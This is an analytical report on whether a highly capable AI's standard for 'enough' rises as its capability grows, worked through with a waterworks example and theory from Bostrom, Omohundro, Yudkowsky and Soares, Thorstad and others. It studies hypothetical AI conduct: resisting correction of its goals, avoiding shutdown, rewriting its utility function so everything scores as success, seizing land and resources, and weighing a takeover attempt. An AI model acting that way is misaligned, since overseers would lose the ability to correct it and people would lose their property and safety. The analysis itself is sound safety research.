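# Would a superintelligent AI's idea of "enough" rise as its capabilities grow?

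## What it means for an AI to have done enough

An AI system that works towards a goal needs some way to tell when the work is finished. A program that sorts a list can easily check whether the list is in order. The task is harder for a system with a loosely worded goal, a wide choice of actions and growing abilities. Such a system might judge that it has done enough, then become more capable and judge that the same result is not enough. Some writers on AI expect this of a superintelligent AI, meaning one that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field.

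An agent's sufficiency standard is the test it uses to decide whether a goal has been met well enough to stop working on it. Its capability is how well it can predict, plan and act, including the resources it can use. This report examines the claim that the sufficiency standard rises as capability rises. No single paper gives the definitive statement of this claim. Several people have argued for similar-sounding claims, and some of those could be true while others are false.

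Suppose a town hands its waterworks to an AI system that must keep the drinking water safe. The operators count this as a success if the chance of unsafe water in any one year is below 1 in 1,000. That threshold is a sufficiency standard. It is also a stopping criterion, a broader term for any rule that ends work on a goal, whether the rule is inside the agent or imposed from outside. If the operators cut off the system's budget every December, that is also a stopping criterion, but it isn't a sufficiency standard because it doesn't depend on whether the water is safe.

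### Goals, utility and thresholds

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else. If safe water is the system's final goal, buying chlorine is an instrumental one.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the agent prefers it. The waterworks might assign 1 to a year that meets the standard and 0 to a year that does not. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a cheap filter gives a 90% chance of meeting the standard and an expensive one gives 99%, their expected utilities are 0.90 and 0.99. A maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility, so it buys the expensive filter, because this utility function doesn't include price. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility meets a set threshold,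 so with a threshold of 0.85 it could buy either filter. Whether it would remain a satisficer once it could rewrite itself is a further problem.

Much of the theory assumes that capable agents will resemble maximisers. The usual reason, which AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is that an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function can lose resources without gaining anything it values. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and never end up better off. A system that inspects its own workings has a reason to remove such inconsistencies before anyone exploits them.

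Some goals are satiable, meaning that an agent can fully meet them, after which more resources add nothing, while more resources can always add something to an open-ended goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use oxygen as an example of a satiable goal in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: a diver with failing equipment will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air do not stockpile it. Wealth is closer to an open-ended goal. "Keep the yearly risk below 1 in 1,000" looks satiable, while "Make the risk as low as possible" is open-ended, and a hurried operator might easily type one when they mean the other.

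### The standard, the reading and the effort

The system has done enough when P(U) < c, where U is the set of conditions that count as unsafe water, P(U) is the chance that at least one of them occurs during the year, and c is the cut-off of 1 in 1,000. Suppose the system has brought the risk down to 1 in 2,000, so the plant passes, and the system then becomes far more capable.

The standard itself could change. The system might decide that 1 in 1,000 is too lax and replace it with 1 in 10,000. That would lower c, and the plant would fail the standard even though its water hadn't changed.

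The system's reading of the standard could change even if the wording and the number stay the same. Suppose it learns that infants are harmed by a chemical nobody tested for, and concludes that "unsafe" covered this chemical all along. If the chemical has a separate 1 in 800 chance of turning up in a given year, the total risk is about 1 in 570, and the plant again fails the standard, this time because U has grown while c has stayed the same.

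The rule for "enough" can also stay fixed while the system puts more effort into making sure it is met. The system cannot observe the risk, P(U), directly, so it has to estimate it. If it is 97% confident that the risk is below the cut-off, more sensors, more laboratory tests and a fence round the reservoir would all reduce the remaining doubt, and a more capable system can take more such measures. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known example. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips makes them, then uses spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility, even though its goal is still 32 paperclips.

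An onlooker would have trouble telling these cases apart, because in each one a system that had stopped is working again, but they need different remedies.

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues distinguish changes in what an agent wants from changes in how it interprets the world. They call the first "motivation drift", as when a person learns to like mushrooms, and the second "representation drift", as when someone decides that cows should count as pets. Hard-wiring the goal would prevent motivation drift, because nothing the agent learned could become a new goal by association. That would hold c at 1 in 1,000. But Herd and colleagues argue that hard-wiring makes representation drift worse, because it removes a safeguard that people have. A Christian who loses faith often goes on helping the poor, having come to value it for its own sake. An agent with one hard-wired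 goal has no other values to fall back on when its understanding of that goal changes.

To deal with a shifting interpretation, they suggest instead that the agent check its reading with particular people. They think this is only moderately promising, because an instruction such as "check with me before you do anything I might not like" also needs interpreting.

Neither measure would restrain the paperclip counter, which has the right goal and reads it correctly. A remedy for excess effort has to limit the effort itself or its side effects. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposes that designers require a powerful system to have little effect on the world at large, instead of spelling out everything it must avoid. They would then have to define "little effect" and make sure the definition still allows useful work, such as treating water.

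### Who expects a growing mind to want more

The physicist Max Tegmark makes the most explicit version of the claim in *Friendly AI* (2017), an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0*. He asks readers to imagine that ants built them as a self-improving robot that shares the ants' goals and helps them build bigger and better anthills. He then asks whether the robot, once it reached human-level understanding, would spend its days on anthills or "develop a taste for more sophisticated questions and pursuits". He suggests that a superintelligence might find human goals just as uninspiring. He argues that people drop their childhood goals as they grow up and often change direction as they learn, and that there is no evidence that this process stops above some level of intelligence.

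This is a claim that the standard itself changes. An earlier paper, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014), relies more on interpretation. It describes a tension between building a better model of the world and keeping one's goals. In his example, designers tell an AI to maximise the number of human souls that reach heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, and later learns that there are no souls. The goal is now undefined because the AI's model of the world has improved, not because the AI has grown bored with it, and the AI can't keep both the new model and the original goal.

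The souls example is the stronger of the two arguments. Readers of the ant story are led to imagine themselves as the robot, so they bring in human curiosity and boredom, when the point at issue is whether a machine would have either. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone wouldn't supply them, because more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including calculating the decimals of pi forever. An agent can also seek information without being curious. Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to seek it because it helps them get other things. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the case for a mind adding curiosity to itself looks good if the only alternative is a total lack of interest in learning. But a mind could also gather facts purely because they are useful.

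Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops, and that the contrary view depends on doubtful assumptions about what goals and values are. A published reply, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, takes Totschnig's argument to rest on the idea that an agent uses values to interpret, adopt and drop goals, and that people may have no control over those values. The reply also notes that Totschnig does not specify these values in computational terms. Until someone does, it is hard to say how they would change the goals of an AI running a waterworks.

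Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, goes further and makes growth part of the definition of intelligence. In *Open-Ended Motivations* he builds on a doctoral thesis by Weaver, which describes an intelligent system as one that keeps itself in existence as an individual and also turns itself into something beyond what it currently is. Each version creates the next with only a crude idea of the result. An observer can often work out afterwards which goals the system was pursuing, but generally can't predict which ones it will pursue after its next transformation. A mind of this type would change its goals almost by definition, but that leaves open whether anyone will build one, and Goertzel himself contrasts it with the reward-maximising systems that most research on learning agents pursues. The definition also doesn't determine which way its goals would change, so it could end up with a laxer standard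 for drinking water, or with no interest in water.

The idea that a growing mind acquires new needs has firmer support, provided that the needs are instrumental. Bostrom points out that the value of resources to an agent depends on what its technology lets it do with them. An agent with mature technology could turn spare matter and energy into computers, backup systems and defences, but they are of no use for this to an agent that cannot build such things. He adds that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it gets new information. The waterworks AI, for example, may need a satellite for its work once it can read satellite data. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a single preference that can never be fully satisfied is enough to make an AI always want more. Their argument does not require any of its preferences to change.

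### Goal preservation

The main reason to expect an AI's final goal to stay the same is Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent deciding whether to change its goal must judge the change by its present goal. A future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one, so the agent rejects the change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists an added interest in checkers because it would then play less chess. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity.

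Both writers list exceptions. An agent might adopt a visible desire for revenge to deter others, or delete part of its utility function because storing it uses more resources than it is worth. Very few of these exceptions involve becoming more intelligent. The closest is Bostrom's agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. If designers told the waterworks AI to keep raising its standards, its standards would rise because of that instruction.

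Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. Let uₜ be the agent's utility function at time t, with values between 0 and 1, let hₜ be the history up to then, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. Their "realistic" agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

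uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

Everitt and colleagues study an agent that scores every later step with its current utility function and correctly predicts its later actions, including the effects of any changes it makes to itself. They prove that if this agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function.

The result fails if either condition changes. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but overlooks how self-modification alters its later choices, so it may damage itself by accident. A "hedonistic" agent scores each later step with whatever utility function it will have by then, so its best move is to install a function that returns 1 for everything, which gives the largest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). A hedonistic agent running a waterworks would declare all water safe. If an AI's standard does change,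 then, it can collapse as well as rise.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler object to the whole argument. They say an agent that gives up a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it pursues the goal before the change and no longer has it afterwards. A critic in an online discussion of the paper responds with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still has the goal and keeping it is a necessary means to a blue wall. This seems right for any agent that cares now about how the wall ends up, and Everitt and colleagues build that kind of concern into their realistic agent. But it does not show that every capable AI must be such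 an agent. Whether an AI is one depends on how people design and train it, and a co-author of the paper accepts in the same discussion that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

Even where goal preservation holds, it covers only changes that an agent knowingly chooses, so it may not prevent motivation drift, which comes about through learning. It also has a drawback, because a realistic agent resists correction. If operators typed 1 in 100 by mistake, the system could resist their attempts to fix it.

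It does not prevent the other two changes. An agent can carefully preserve the wording of the goal "keep the water safe" and still learn that "safe" covers more than it had thought. An agent that never changes its goal has, if anything, more reason to keep checking that it has met it.

The argument also applies only to final goals. Goal preservation keeps the figure of 1 in 1,000 fixed if it is part of the system's final goal. But if the final goal is a healthy town, and the figure is only the operators' rough stand-in for that, the system will revise the figure whenever it finds that another would be better for the town's health.

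## Why a fixed goal can still call for more effort

An AI may keep its original goal, interpret it the same way, and still put more effort into achieving it as its capability grows. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe three ways this could happen. The AI may have one preference that it can never fully satisfy, it may never be certain that it has succeeded, or it may have something to defend for the rest of time.

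### One preference that never runs out

As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a single open-ended preference is enough to keep an AI wanting more, even if it could meet nearly all its others with the energy from one nuclear power station. The arithmetic is simple. Let the AI divide its resources among eleven preferences. Each of the first ten adds 1 to its utility if it receives one unit of resources, and nothing beyond that. The eleventh is open-ended but weak, and adds only 0.001 per unit. Total utility is

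U = min(r₁, 1) + min(r₂, 1) + … + min(r₁₀, 1) + 0.001r₁₁

where r₁ to r₁₁ are the amounts each preference receives, and min(r, 1) means r or 1, whichever is smaller. With 10 units, the AI spends everything on the ten satiable preferences, because a unit is worth a thousand times more there. With 1,000 units, it spends 10 on those and the other 990 on the eleventh. Someone who had only seen the AI with 10 units could reasonably think that 10 units were all it wanted.

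The argument assumes that the values of the AI's preferences are added together, but they might combine differently. If the AI's utility equaled the value of its least satisfied preference, it would have no use for more than 1,010 units. The eleventh preference would reach a value of 1 after receiving 1,000 units, and utility could not rise further because the other ten preferences cannot go above 1.

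When an AI adds its preferences together, some may count against taking things, which can also hold it back. If it loses 0.002 for every unit it takes from people and gains 0.001 from using it, it will leave those units alone. But suppose it loses a fixed amount, say 5, for taking over the town's reservoir. It will leave the reservoir alone while it can get fewer than 5,000 units out of it, but take it once better technology lets it get more. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about chimpanzees. Many people care about them and hardly anyone wishes them harm, but people also want land and wood, so chimpanzees lose their habitat.

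Satiable preferences can also cause trouble while they are unmet. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, which good people feel too, but which would lead most people to lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat. It proposes satisfying the AI preferences that take few resources to satisfy, so that the AI doesn't need to get around its developers' control to satisfy them itself. This would work for the ten satiable preferences in the example but not for the eleventh. Some satiable preferences also take a lot of resources to satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI might be satisfied with a few solar systems and still strip the Earth first, because that is where it starts.

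### A success that is never certain

An AI with a single modest goal could still find more to do. Yudkowsky and Soares made this argument at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on aligning advanced AI with human goals. Their example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps pouring until the cauldron overflows.

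Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It gets nothing extra for extra water, so the goal looks limited. But the broom can't be sure that the cauldron is full, so it has to work with expected utility:

E[U] = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

Maximising expected utility therefore means maximising the probability of success. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk by Soares, says this is what makes a limited task open-ended. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, and has resources to spare, will look for ways to become surer. It might add water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an earlier talk, Yudkowsky adds that the probability never reaches 1, so it can always go a little higher. A robot with galaxy-scale technology might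 dump enormous volumes of water on the cauldron for a tiny increase in that probability.

Bostrom's agent that makes 32 paperclips and keeps checking them is in the same position. Let e be the chance that something is wrong with the batch, and d the chance that a test detects an existing fault. If the agent can repair any fault it finds, a test raises the chance of success by e × d. With e = 0.001 and d = 0.5, the first test raises it by 0.0005. If that test finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.0005, and a second test raises the chance of success by about 0.00025.

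These figures hold only if the tests are independent. Reading the same faulty gauge twice would add very little, so the agent has a reason to build different instruments and acquire the resources for them. The agent must also be able to act on what it finds. Bostrom notes that in standard models, information that will never affect a decision has no value. A remaining doubt that no action could reduce would therefore not keep the agent working.

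### What cheaper effort does

Bostrom attaches a condition to the paperclip case, which is that getting more resources has no relevant cost to the agent. The waterworks shows how much depends on this. Suppose the system's utility is 1 if the town's water stays safe all year and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of failure starts at 0.001, and each unit of effort, such as another independent round of tests and repairs, halves it. If a unit costs k, measured on the same scale as utility, then the expected utility after n units is

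1 − 0.001/2ⁿ − kn

The nth unit reduces the chance of failure by 0.001/2ⁿ, so it is worth buying only if that is more than k.

If k is zero, one more unit of effort is always worth adding, so there is no best amount. The system stops only when it runs out of resources or useful things to do.

Now let k be 0.000001. The ninth unit reduces the chance of failure by about 0.000002, which is more than the penalty for using it. The tenth would reduce it by slightly less than 0.000001, so the system stops at nine. If the system then becomes more capable and the penalty per unit falls to a thousandth of what it was, it stops at 19. The table also shows what happens if each unit works better, or if returns diminish more slowly.

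| How effort reduces the chance of failure | Cost per unit | Units bought | Chance of failure left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit halves it | 0.000001 | 9 | 1 in 512,000 | 0.000009 |
| Each unit halves it | 0.000000001 | 19 | 1 in 524 million | 0.000000019 |
| Each unit cuts it to a quarter | 0.000001 | 5 | 1 in 1 million | 0.000005 |
| n units cut it to 0.001/(n + 1) | 0.000001 | 31 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.000031 |
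| n units cut it to 0.001/(n + 1) | 0.000000001 | 999 | 1 in 1 million | 0.000001 |

When each unit halves the risk, a thousandfold fall in cost roughly doubles the effort, and the system spends less than a four-hundredth of what it spent before. From then on effort grows slowly. Each further halving of the cost adds one unit, so another thousandfold fall would take the system only from 19 units to 29. But this slow growth comes from assuming that returns diminish very quickly. If n units reduce the risk to 0.001/(n + 1), the same fall in cost takes the system from 31 units to 999. (Cheaper search raises an agent's reservation value, the quality at which it stops looking for a better option, for much the same reason.)

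Greater capability can also reduce effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that smarter and better-resourced agents get more done with the same effort. If each unit cuts the risk to a quarter instead of a half, the system stops after five units instead of nine, and the water ends up safer. So a fixed goal calls for more effort if capability mainly makes effort easier to expend, but may call for less if it mainly makes effort more effective.

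The system can have a large effect on other people even when its total cost is low, because the cost k includes only what the system counts as a cost. If it doesn't count other people's land, 19 units could mean 19 new reservoirs on other people's farms. The operators, who wanted a risk below 1 in 1,000, would have stopped after the first. Capping the system's utility would not help by itself, because it is already capped at 1.

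Bostrom expects resources from space to become radically easier to acquire as technology matures. An AI could build and launch a single self-reproducing probe, whose descendants could gradually colonise much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could then find distant matter worth collecting. Acquiring resources would remain harder for an AI whose rivals had already taken those within reach.

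Effort can also do harm. Suppose each unit of effort has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of contaminating the water, because a crew has to open a pipe to fit a sensor. The system would then stop after nine units even if effort required no resources. A more capable system might find a safer way to fit sensors, which could raise that limit.

Soares gives another reason for caution about limits like these: a system with a limited overall goal may have parts with goals of their own. A component that optimizes memory use, for example, could have an open-ended goal even if the system as a whole does not.

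### Defending a result indefinitely

An AI may also keep working to protect a finished job. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to defend one thing until the end of time, and so gathers matter and builds defences in case distant aliens arrive millions of years later. An AI whose only aim was to paint a particular car red could spend extra energy making sure the car was red, then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. Such an AI might see people as a threat even if they wanted nothing it had, because they could build a rival superintelligence.

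How much defence a goal needs depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the chance of failure is p each year, the chance of no failure in T years is (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 0.001, that chance is 99.9% for one year, about 37% for 1,000 years and less than 0.005% for 10,000. To have a 99.9% chance of safe water for 1,000 years, the waterworks system would have to cut the yearly risk to about 1 in 1,000,000.

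If a goal has no end date, such as keeping a water supply safe forever, any constant yearly risk of failure, however small, makes failure certain in the long run. To have a chance of never failing, the system has to keep lowering the risk, fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total. If the risk is 0.0005 in the first year and halves every year after that, the total is 0.001, and the water has at least a 99.9% chance of staying safe forever. If each unit of effort halves that year's risk from a starting point of 0.001, this takes one unit in the first year, two in the second and 100 in the hundredth. The system has to do more each year even if neither its goal nor its capability changes. A system told to keep the water safe only until 31 December doesn't have to keep increasing its effort in this way.

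An AI might also care less about the distant future. Bostrom asks whether discounting would eventually make it stop expanding, and concludes that it would not. With a yearly discount factor γ, a probe that costs K and brings in resources worth V after d years is worth sending in year t if

Vγᵗ⁺ᵈ > Kγᵗ, which simplifies to Vγᵈ > K

The launch date t doesn't affect whether a probe is worth sending, because discounting shrinks future costs and benefits by the same proportion. If a probe is worth sending now, an identical one will be worth sending in 100 million years.

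The delay d still matters. With γ at 0.99, a benefit that arrives after 1,000 years counts for about 0.004% of its full value, and one that arrives after a million years counts for practically nothing. Discounting is therefore a much stronger objection to building defences now against aliens who are millions of years away than to fitting a spare filter for next year. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons an AI might have for not developing a technology. But if effort has no downside, discounting doesn't matter, because even a benefit a million years away is worth pursuing.

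### Whether this would be true of most AIs

All of this describes what a maximiser would do if it had certain preferences. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that advanced AIs in general would seek power to a disastrous degree. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims: that some things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals ("Goal Realization"); that a wide range of agents would probably try to get them ("Goal Pursuit"); and that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity ("Catastrophic Goal Pursuit").

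None of these claims follows from the one before. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. To show that an AI would take everything it could use, one has to show that nothing else it cares about would stop it.

This is a good objection to quickly concluding that an AI will take resources just because they are useful. It also bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard or impossible to satisfy. By the same reasoning, messier goals are more likely to include one that counts against taking what belongs to others.

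A very weak open-ended preference is enough to make an AI use idle resources, but a restraint protects only the things it covers, and it has to outweigh whatever the AI could gain by ignoring it. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for agents that value some goal so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm of disempowering people, and asks why anyone should expect misalignment that severe. Part of the answer is that the achievable amount depends on capability. The AI that spared the reservoir while it could get fewer than 5,000 units from it was not severely misaligned by this test. It became so as its capability grew, even though its preferences stayed the same.

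Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a formal model of this kind of trade-off, which Thorstad (2024) examines in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The model divides the universe into regions and adds up the agent's utility over all regions and times, without discounting. Suppose the state of one region can change the agent's utility by at most B. If the agent can take resources from that region and use them to gain more than B elsewhere, every optimal plan involves taking resources from it.

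Thorstad replies that designers choose how much weight each region gets. If they gave a high weight to the region where people live, the agent would move resources into it. They could also bound its utility, make it averse to risk or rule out certain acts. The waterworks calculation shows that a bound is not enough by itself, but a prohibition would work if it held.

Whether a limit on an AI's effort would hold is disputed. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognise when an instruction is not meant literally, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do. Yudkowsky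 and Soares predict that training an AI not to try too hard would produce only a "surface patch". They say that a rule of pushing the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than a rule of pushing a little but not too much. They describe their argument about adding preferences together as a simplification of this deeper point, which they present as a lesson from past research and do not support with an experiment.

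Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, the theorem is that for most ways of assigning rewards to states of the world, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad suggests replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move around counting sheep but which it can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents would choose to enter. If that seems wrong because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether agents would avoid shutdown. This is a serious problem for arguments about most possible rewards, but it doesn't affect the three arguments from Yudkowsky and Soares, which start from a particular preference.

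In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney partly replies to Thorstad's earlier paper. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Suppose one position allows everything another allows, and a little more in every direction. Tarsney proves that a maximiser with randomly chosen goals will almost certainly pick the first, and will accept a small enough risk to get it.

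Most real choices are less clear-cut, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. The two agents would choose different positions, so no single ranking of the positions by power would predict both choices.

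Tarsney accepts that real AIs may have values that steer them away from power, and does not argue that their goals will be random. The prediction that an AI will seek power is strongest for an agent that could gain almost total control. Tarsney expects most maximisers to have reason to seek such control unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has very serious downsides.

The waterworks system already has a 99.9% chance of success. Suppose it could also try to take over the town. A successful takeover would make safe water certain, but the attempt has a probability p of failing and leaving the water unsafe. The system would try only if p were below 1 in 1,000. After nine units of ordinary effort, p would have to be below 1 in 512,000. The safer the system has made the water by ordinary means, the less it could gain from a takeover. But greater capability would also make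 the attempt less likely to fail, so the system's choice depends on whether p falls faster than the remaining risk to the water.

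## Standards that rise with cheaper search or past success

An agent often has to choose from options it has not yet seen, such as designs for a new water filter. Examining each design takes time or money, so the agent has to decide how good a design must be before it stops looking. Under the best rule for setting this standard, the standard rises as examining a design takes less time or money. Under a rule that the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955, it rises with past success. Either rule could raise a more capable AI's standard without any change in its final goal.

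### The reservation value

In 1970 the economist John McCall described an unemployed worker who receives job offers one at a time and loses something by waiting for the next. The worker does best by accepting the first offer above a certain wage, called the reservation wage. The same reasoning gives a reservation value for filter designs. Let x be the unknown quality of the next design, c the cost of examining it, and r the quality of the best design so far. Another look helps only if x turns out to be higher than r. The reservation value is the r at which the average gain from another look equals its cost:

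c = E[max(x − r, 0)]

The waterworks system should keep looking while its best design is below this value, and stop once it is above.

Suppose a design's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. A new design beats r with probability 1 − r, and beats it by (1 − r)/2 on average. The equation becomes c = (1 − r)²/2, so

r = 1 − √(2c)

Each look has a 1 − r chance of ending the search, so the system needs 1/(1 − r) looks on average.

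| Cost of one look | Reservation value | Average number of looks | Average quality accepted | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the number of looks rises from 2.5 to 100, but their total cost falls to a fortieth. A design of quality 0.7 would end the search in the first case but not in the other two. The system's utility function is the same throughout, and 0.7 would be good enough again if looking became as costly as it was at first. A reservation value therefore differs from a standard that the system has come to hold for its own sake.

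Whether a lower cost per look reduces the total cost of a search depends on how quality varies between designs. On average, the total cost equals the margin by which the accepted design exceeds the reservation value, r. If quality cannot exceed 1, that margin shrinks as r approaches 1. But suppose quality has no upper limit, and the chance that a design exceeds quality x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. At a cost of 0.005 per look, the reservation value is 10 and the search takes an average of 1,000 looks, for a total cost of 5. At 0.00005 per look, the reservation value is 100 and the search takes an average of a million looks, for a total cost of 50. When a few options are vastly better than the rest, a lower cost per look can lead an agent to spend more on searching.

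Martin Weitzman, another economist, extended the rule in 1979 to options that differ in cost and possible payoff. He pictured the options as closed boxes, so the problem became known as Pandora's box. As the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains, each box has its own reservation value, which depends only on its cost and its possible contents. The agent opens the box with the highest reservation value first, and stops when its best find exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

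This rule can favour a box that looks unpromising. Suppose a conventional filter is certain to have a quality of 0.6, and testing it reduces the payoff by 0.01. An experimental membrane has a 10% chance of a quality of 1 and is otherwise worthless, and testing it reduces the payoff by 0.02. The filter's reservation value is 0.59. The membrane's is 0.8, because 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02, so the system should test the membrane first. Now suppose the system has a design of quality 0.7 and has never thought of the membrane. It stops, because 0.7 is higher than the filter's reservation value. If it later becomes capable enough to think of the membrane, it should start searching again, even though each test reduces the payoff by as much as before.

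Developers have begun to use the rule with AI systems. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) applies it to choosing between AI models when estimating each one's value for a task takes substantial resources. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer that a language model writes as a box. A common method is to generate a fixed number of answers, score them with a second model and keep the best. Their method uses the scores so far to estimate whether another answer would be worth the computation. In tests on 200 prompts with four language models and two scoring models, it matched the quality of the fixed method with 15–35% fewer answers.

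Their method also gives the search a stopping point. It assigns full utility to any answer that scores at least as well as the top 1% of the model's answers to that prompt, and no more for a higher score. Once the model has written such an answer, which would take about 100 tries on average, another can't add anything, so the search should stop however little compute it would take to continue. Bostrom's paperclip counter never reaches this point because there is always some chance that it has failed. Here, utility depends only on the score, which the system can read directly. But the top 1% is relative to the model's own ability. A better model writes better answers, so an answer that was good enough for the old model could fall short under the same rule for the new one.

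### When to stop thinking

An agent can also search by thinking, and it has to decide when to stop thinking and act. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated this as a decision that weighs the benefits of more thinking against the resources it uses. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out a version in which the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus a penalty for the computing used. The agent stops when no computation has a positive value.

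Suppose the waterworks system expects one treatment plan to be worth 0.70 and another 0.65. A simulation has a 20% chance of showing that the second plan is really worth 0.95, and otherwise the system will keep the first. The simulation improves the decision by 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.05 on average, so it is worth running only if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.05.

Faster hardware makes computing cheaper, so a more capable system might think for longer about the same decision. But it might also find the right answer sooner and have nothing useful left to compute. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which describes a design for AI agents that operate computer programs, also treats the delay from reasoning, gathering evidence and checking results as a drawback. If contaminated water is already reaching a town, a long delay is harmful even when the computing is almost free.

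Deciding whether to keep thinking also takes thought, and so does deciding whether that extra thought is worthwhile. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this "Hamlet's problem" and avoids the endless regress by accepting a less than optimal decision at the highest level. An agent that does this always has at least one stopping criterion it has not justified by calculation. Greater capability could move that criterion to a higher level but would not remove the need for it.

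### Simon's rule for aspirations

Simon thought that people make decisions by examining options one at a time and taking the first that meets their aspiration level, rather than by calculating what would be best. The aspiration level is a target that they may raise or lower depending on their results. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, quotes his rule that the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Because the level falls, a person who keeps failing will eventually find something acceptable. Simon added that people may instead respond to failure by considering more options, and that more persistent people rely more on this.

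He described the rule as vague and left the formula open. A common way to write it is

A(t+1) = A(t) + α(x(t) − A(t))

where A(t) is the aspiration level in round t, x(t) is the result in that round, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the aspiration follows results.

Suppose the waterworks system scores 100 for water quality and has an aspiration of 100. Its score then rises by 10 a round, and α is 0.5. In the next three rounds it scores 110, 120 and 130, while its aspiration is 100, 105 and 112.5, so the score is ahead by 10, then 15, then 17.5. Each round halves the existing gap and adds 10, so the gap levels off at 20, because half of 20 plus 10 is 20. If the score rises by g a round, the gap levels off at g/α.

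From then on the aspiration also rises by 10 a round as long as the results keep improving, and the system meets it every time. So a standard can rise for ever without making an agent dissatisfied. If the system stops work each round once it meets its aspiration, a higher aspiration doesn't necessarily mean more work either, because greater capability may make the higher results easy.

### What keeps a standard unmet

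For results to stay below the aspiration, something has to push the aspiration ahead of them. One possibility is a fixed increase of m in every round, on top of Simon's adjustment:

A(t+1) = A(t) + α(x(t) − A(t)) + m

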